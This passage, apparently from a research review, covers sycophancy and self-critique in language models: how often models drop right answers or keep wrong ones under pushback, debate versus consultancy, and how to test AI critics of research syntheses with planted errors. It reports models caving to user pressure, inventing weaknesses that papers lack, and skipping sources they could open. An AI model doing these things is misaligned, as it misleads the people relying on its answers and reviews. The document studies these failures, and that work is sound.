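This may also help explain why models in *Who Flips?* found an argument more persuasive when it was credited to them. Both results fit a tendency to give extra weight to whatever the prompt presents as the model's own, but its strength varies. Crediting the argument to the model raised Gemma-4-26B's rate by less than a point, and Yin and colleagues found almost no effect when Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own choices.

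#### What role doesn't explain

Models also respond to arguments when no user is pressing them. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, gave nine models neutral questions about disputed issues, such as school uniforms and drone warfare, along with arguments that people had written for one or both sides. All nine changed their positions on many issues depending on which arguments they read. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, found a similar effect, which usually weakened when the arguments were about a different question. So the models were responding at least partly to what the arguments said. When a model challenges its own answer by listing only objections, it also reads arguments for only one side.

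Pressure from a user can also affect the answer. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user talk to 13 assistants about 38 contested topics. When the user repeatedly asked for the assistant's opinion, the median assistant took whichever side the user was on for 50 per cent of topics. This rose to 79 per cent when the user argued a side without asking for an opinion.

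A model's role therefore explains part of how readily it gives way, but it doesn't fully reconcile *Who Flips?* with the debate results. Prasad and Nguyen's models never had to say whether their side was right, and no experiment here tested the same model on the same argument in both roles, once as a debater and once after giving its own answer. A self-challenge combines both roles, since the model attacks its answer and then has to judge the attack.

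### Dropping right answers and keeping wrong ones

A self-challenge can fail by dropping a right answer or by keeping a wrong one. Reducing one error is easy if the other doesn't matter, because a model that never revises will never drop a right answer. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the challenge, d the share of those that the model drops, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Then

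change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × d

If 80 per cent of answers start out right, a challenge improves accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects (c) is more than four times the share of right answers it makes wrong (d). Models that are usually right therefore need to be very selective about when they revise.

In Kim and Khashabi's test, models corrected 66.4 per cent of their wrong answers after a full rebuttal from a user, but also abandoned 45.2 per cent of their right ones. About half the answers were right at first, so the rebuttals helped overall. If 80 per cent had been right, accuracy would have fallen by about 23 points at the same rates, and by about 14 with the model acting as a judge. This calculation is only illustrative, because the test used questions on which models disagreed, and every wrong answer faced a rebuttal arguing for the right one. A model challenging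 its own answer may not find the right alternative.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, counted both errors on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each answer, they wrote either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", with no further information. Their counts give these rates:

| Model | Right answers dropped, "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers still wrong, "Are you sure?" | Right answers dropped, "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers still wrong, "You are wrong!" |
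|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 77% | 8% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 86% | 71% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 91% | 23% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 91% | 19% | 86% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped ten times as many right answers when told it was wrong as when asked if it was sure, but corrected only one more wrong answer. GPT-5.2 dropped more right answers when asked if it was sure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same sensitivity to wording in about 760,000 tests of eleven leading models. The models' ranking when a user flatly contradicted them was almost unrelated to their ranking when a user expressed doubt without naming the opposite answer. A low rate of dropped right answers under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low under a self-challenge with different wording.

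A single number that combines the two errors doesn't show a developer which one a model makes. Saadat and Nemzer's overall score gives two points if the answers before and after the challenge are both right, one if only one is, and none if both are wrong. A model therefore gets the same credit for dropping a right answer as for correcting a wrong one, and the score amounts to the average of the two accuracies. A count of changed answers also treats these two kinds of change alike.

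Other researchers report the errors separately. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) uses "flip rate" for right answers that become wrong and "recovery rate" for wrong answers that become right. Its two models, each with under two billion parameters, dropped about 42 per cent of right answers under pushback and corrected about 13 per cent of wrong ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls these two kinds of change regressive and progressive sycophancy.

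The content of a challenge has to match the error being tested. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests right answers with pushback that adds no information, and wrong answers with relevant evidence. This distinguishes caving in to pressure from learning from evidence. It warns that training a model to resist pressure can also make it worse at accepting evidence. But when a model challenges its own answer, it has no advance information about whether its objection will be empty or sound. A test of self-challenge should therefore use the same instructions for right and wrong answers, and have the model write its own objections to both.

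The model's stated confidence is unlikely to show which changes to trust. In Li and colleagues' study, confidence was barely related to whether an answer was right. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that model judges reported confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in every evaluation, including those they later reversed when challenged. After a reversal, the judges usually wrote a new justification that had little in common with the old one, so a fluent explanation for a change isn't a sign that the model has found an error.

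Some answers would also change if the model were just asked again. To allow for this, Huang and Zhang compare each conversation that contains a challenge with an otherwise identical one that leaves it out. A developer can test a self-challenge the same way by also having the model answer a second time without writing objections, then comparing how many right answers it drops and how many wrong ones it corrects with and without the objections.

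## Challenging a research synthesis, compared with debate part by part

A model that challenges its own answer lacks several parts of a debate. A user can find substitutes for some of them, but others have to come from training.

| Part of a debate | Does one model challenging itself have it? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed rewards | No | None while it answers, though a developer can train a critic against an author beforehand |
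| A separate judge | No | A fresh copy, a different model or a person |
| Access to evidence | Yes, if it still has the sources or can search for them | Not needed, but the user may have to make it open them |
| The chance to reply | In form only, since it writes both sides | The author answers a critic working in a separate context |
| A final point that can be checked | Only if its objection names one | A rule that each objection must cite a passage, a figure or a missing study |
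| Repeated training | No, unless a developer has trained it on debates | A record of how often its past objections held up, which tells the reader how far to trust it |

Opposed rewards are the hardest part of debate to replace, because a model told to attack an answer isn't penalized for a weak attack. The chance to reply may matter least, since a single critique produced the whole gain when models judged programs and puzzles. Access to evidence and a final point that the judge can check matter more. Debate has mostly helped judges by giving them a passage or a precise flaw to check, and one model can supply both.

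Separating the critic from the author is easy, but the benefit is uncertain. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same model review them. A review in a new conversation scored 28.6 out of 100 on a scale that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7, but a single review there scored 27.1, too close to 28.6 to tell apart. Song had first reported that the new conversation clearly beat the single review too, but withdrew that claim after failing to verify one batch of records.

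Using a different model as the critic has clearer support. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used the same 150 errors. One review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7 per cent of them, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair wasn't measurably better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

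### Is a self-challenge a form of consultancy?

When a model challenges its own synthesis, it chooses the answer, the objections and the replies, and it has no incentive to include a fact that would overturn its conclusion. The reader is in much the same position as a client whose consultant says, "You may worry about small samples, but there are twenty studies." The consultant has raised an objection but is still the client's only adviser. A reader who sees only the final answer is worse off than the judge in a consultancy, who can at least ask questions.

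Questions help when the judge can assess the replies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports simulations in which one model defends an answer and a second model challenges it, then accepts or rejects it. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The answers Haiku accepted unchanged were right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the rest. On harder questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's acceptance did not indicate that an answer was right, since it accepted unchanged 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and only 25 per cent of its right ones.

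There are also good reasons to consider a self-challenge more than consultancy. In most experiments, consultants had to defend a side chosen by coin toss. A model challenging its own answer has at least been told to look for the passage that refutes it, and it may change its conclusion. Judges also learned no more from untrained debaters who spoke once each than from two separate consultants, one for each side. The debaters are often copies of one model, so a single model writing both cases could give the judge much the same text.

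How closely challenging a synthesis resembles debate depends on who judges the objections. If the model weighs its own objections and passes on only a conclusion, it acts as a consultant to the reader. If an outside judge reads both cases with the evidence attached, the arrangement is closer to a short debate between untrained debaters, though it still has no opponent whose reward depends on finding what the author missed.

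### Why a synthesis is hard to challenge

No quick test can settle whether a four-day week lowers test scores, and experts are less reliable judges of such questions than one might hope. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists with PhD-level training checked claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers had hidden 143 claims with known answers among the others, and the specialists judged 60.8 per cent of these correctly. Since 120 of the 143 were unsupported, rejecting every claim would have scored 84 per cent.

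A synthesis can mislead through its choice of sources and the weight it gives them, even when every sentence is accurate. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a checker has to establish whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the writer dealt with contrary evidence and other interpretations. A reader can check the support against the cited papers, but omissions are harder to find because the contrary evidence may not appear anywhere in the text.

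Suppose the school review had found 23 studies and left out three that reported lower scores. The remaining 20 would support the conclusion. A critic who saw only the finished text could check every sentence against its source and find nothing wrong.

Reviewers also miss omissions within a single paper. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. One was the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system noted that it was missing. A careful human reviewer might have, because such a statement is something to look for. A critic of a synthesis likewise needs some idea of what should be there, such as a list of every study the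 author found.

A challenge can also leave the starting assumption unquestioned. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 5 took its entire thesis about the effect of a change in some diagrams from one source paper. When asked for the weakest point of its review, the model conceded that a causal link was inferred, not observed. It never raised the possibility that it was merely repeating the paper, and an evaluation gave the work full marks. The equivalent in the school review would be to take "no harm" from an earlier review and then question only the sample sizes.

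A model may also fail to use the underlying records even when it has access to them. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents, which search for sources and write up what they find, on document collections that mixed original records with misleading summaries. The agents didn't consistently look for the records when a document contained an attractive direct answer.

### Research systems with a challenge step

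Google's Co-Scientist is the best-known system that uses something like debate. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes several agents, all built on Gemini 2.0, that generate scientific hypotheses, review them and rewrite the best ones. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs by simulating a scientific debate about them and picking a winner. The results feed a tournament that uses Elo ratings, as in chess, so a hypothesis gains more points for beating a highly rated opponent than a weak one. No agent is rewarded for defeating another, so the "debate" is closer to one model weighing both sides.

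The simulated debate improved the rankings under some conditions. Gottweis and colleagues compared it with a plain request to choose the better of two ideas, using pairs in which one idea was correct. Over 2,000 ordinary pairs, the debate was no more accurate with Gemini Flash 2.0 but more accurate with Flash 2.5. Over 1,800 pairs of highly rated ideas, it was more accurate with both. The debate also nearly removed a tendency to favour whichever idea came second. A simulated debate takes more text than a plain choice, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

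With a search tool, Co-Scientist's reviewing agent gave published ideas much lower scores for novelty, but it was only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without search, it rated ideas from published papers as very likely novel, with an average score of 6.14, which fell to 2.38 with search. Search also raised its scores for correctness, but every idea in that test was correct, so the higher scores don't show that the agent could tell right ideas from wrong ones. On science questions with both right and wrong answers, search raised the chance that it scored a right answer above a wrong one only from 64.3 to 65.1 per cent.

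Rewriting the hypotheses may have helped too. On 134 science questions, the best original hypothesis was right 70.9 per cent of the time and the best rewritten one 75.4 per cent. The uncertainty range for the difference is from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11, and Gottweis and colleagues included only questions on which a rewritten hypothesis had ranked first. Laboratory tests confirmed some of Co-Scientist's proposals, including drugs that inhibited leukaemia cells, but experts helped select what to test, and the tests don't measure how much the debates contributed.

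Another system, also called AutoResearch, uses a critic with a fresh context. The critic receives the hypothesis, plan, results and criteria, but not the reasoning of the agent that produced them (*AutoResearch*, 2026). If the evidence is insufficient, the system must diagnose the problem, revise the work or rerun the experiment. On an image-search project, the system's developers confirmed five problems in its work, compared with 11 to 27 for other research systems. The systems differ in many other ways, so the critic may not explain the lower count.

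Removing one step at a time gives better evidence about what that step does. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers. Removing the system's literature search lowered the share of known issues it found by 14.6 percentage points. Removing its check of the experimental design raised the rate at which it wrongly marked claims as supported from 6.8 to 12.7 per cent. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) reports that removing a verifier from a report-writing system made citations and facts less accurate. But the verifier also kept the system running, and without it the system completed only 68 of 100 reports.

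An AI reviewer can catch more citation errors when it is required to consult the cited papers than when it is only allowed to. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve AI reviewers, including their own, Skepthical, which has to retrieve cited papers. In astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 46.7 per cent of planted citation errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7 per cent. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, had access to the same online archive but never retrieved a paper. In machine-learning papers, however, Claude Code caught 60.0 per cent and Skepthical 53.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The models had probably learned enough of that literature in training to spot many of the errors without looking anything up.

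The strongest evidence for an outside judge comes from *DeepFact*. The specialists first checked the claims alone, then saw an AI agent's verdicts and evidence and decided whether to change their own verdicts. In the first round, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8 to 80.4 per cent. The agent alone was right on about 73 per cent, so the specialists weren't just copying it. They accepted its correction on 32 of the 40 claims where they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own verdict on 19 of the 23 where they had been right and it was wrong. Two more rounds with stronger agents brought their accuracy to 90.9 per cent. No comparison group rechecked the claims without an agent, so part of the gain may come from taking another look. The test also included too few sound claims to show much about how often such a process would reject good work.

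### A procedure for the school review

These results suggest a procedure for challenging a synthesis, although no experiment has tested the whole sequence. The steps marked "inference" are supported only by argument, while the others have some support from related tasks. Loweimi and colleagues recommend adding critique and verification only when a mistake would have serious consequences, which is probably true of a school district's decision about whether to drop Friday classes.

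1. State the claim and what would refute it, so that the author can't decide afterwards that no objection is serious enough. The claim is that average scores are no lower than they would have been with a five-day week. The author agrees to withdraw it if fewer than ten independent data sets support it, or if studies that allow for earlier trends mostly find a loss. (Inference.)

2. Give the claim to a critic in a fresh context, preferably a different model, because it may notice errors that the author's model misses. The critic must open all twenty papers, since agents often don't when reading is optional. It also gets a list of every study the author found and the reason for each exclusion, and runs its own search for missing ones. (The list is inference.)

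3. Require objections that somebody can check. Each must cite a passage, a figure or a missing study, and explain how the conclusion would change. The critic may also report that it found no serious flaw, because a model that has to object may invent something. *ActReview* (2026) found that when GPT-5.1 was asked about a type of weakness that a paper didn't have, it made one up 68.6 per cent of the time. Here, the critic lists the state, years and data source of each study and finds that seven share one state's data.

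4. Check the objections against the papers, because a fluent objection can be false. The checker confirms the overlap and finds that the state's schools were improving before they switched. The author replies that two of the seven papers allowed for this and still found no loss. The checker confirms that too, and finds that the other five made no such allowance.

5. Let a judge decide without knowing which model wrote the review or the objection, in case the judge favours its own work or a famous name. The judge counts the seven papers as one data set, which leaves fourteen. Neither condition for withdrawing the claim has been met, so the claim stands, but with less confidence than twenty independent studies would justify. (Hiding the names is inference.)

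6. Record what remains unresolved, so that a reader doesn't mistake an open question for a settled one. Nobody has established whether the state made its tests easier in the year the schools switched, which could hide a loss even in the two better papers. (Inference.)

The list in step 3 has to cover every paper. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* argues that passing a check is evidence only if the check had a known chance of exposing an error. If the critic had picked two of the twenty papers at random, the chance that both belonged to the group of seven would have been only 11 per cent (7/20 × 6/19), so finding no overlap between them would have meant very little.

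Keeping notes in a fixed structure may help the critic as well as the reader. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that logs its evidence as it investigates a paper. When free-form reasoning replaced the log, the score for how well its reviews were grounded in the paper fell from 0.64 to 0.26. This result supports logging evidence during the review, but it doesn't show that a list of open questions leads readers to better decisions.

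The procedure works least well for disputes about how much weight studies deserve. A checker can establish that seven papers share their data, but not how much a careful study of one state should count relative to thirteen weaker ones from elsewhere. The judge can only explain the chosen weighting and report how a different one would change the conclusion.

### Testing the challenge with planted errors

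To test a challenge step with planted errors, a tester might write four versions of the school review:

| Version | What the tester changes | What the challenge should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Nothing, and all twenty studies are independent | The conclusion stays as it was |
| Overlap | Seven studies share one state's data | The review counts them once |
| Omission | Three studies that found lower scores are missing | The critic finds them and the conclusion changes |
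| Weighting | A study of 40 pupils counts as much as one of 40,000 | The review corrects the weights |

The errors have to be hard enough, but still possible to find. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught nearly everything, and deleting text helped make the later set harder. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) checked that its errors could be found before using them. Its design also attributes manuscripts to either highly ranked or made-up institutions. A tester could adapt this to learn whether it is worth hiding the author's name from the judge.

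A test of critics needs sound versions as well as flawed ones, because a critic can catch more errors by objecting more often. The eleven systems in Litvak's main comparison made about 3,600 comments on ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments that matched no planted error were justified. Zubeldia and colleagues included an unaltered copy of each paper alongside three copies with planted errors, 357 errors in all. For most systems, a panel of models, with some help from automatic checks, judged less than 10 per cent of the objections to the unaltered copies to be clearly false. The panel rejected many more of the objections to the mathematics, 30 per cent in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning.

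An unaltered paper can contain errors of its own, so an objection to it isn't necessarily a false alarm. For a synthesis, the tester could avoid this problem by building the sound version from a small set of studies that several experts have checked in full.

The tester should then compare the full procedure with simpler alternatives, allowing each the same amount of computing, including what the models use to reread sources. These should include writing the review again without any objections, having the model challenge its own review in the original conversation, and giving a judge only the relevant quotations. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that Skepthical's lead may not come from its design, because it made more model calls than its competitors and used models from three companies. But more computing doesn't always help. Litvak ran the same general-purpose models three times and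 found no additional errors, so the gain from pooling came from using different systems.

One overall score wouldn't show where a procedure fails. The tester needs to record separately whether the critic raised the planted error, whether the judge accepted the objection, and whether the final text changed. If the critic finds the error but the judge dismisses the objection, a better critic wouldn't fix the problem.

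The number of errors also limits how small a difference a test can detect. If two procedures each catch around 60 per cent of a different set of 100 errors, their scores would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Testing both procedures on the same errors makes smaller differences detectable.

Litvak notes that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so a test should also include natural errors. Published reviews that later evidence overturned would provide some. The models' training data would have to end before that evidence appeared, or the models might reproduce the answer from their training data instead of finding the flaw.
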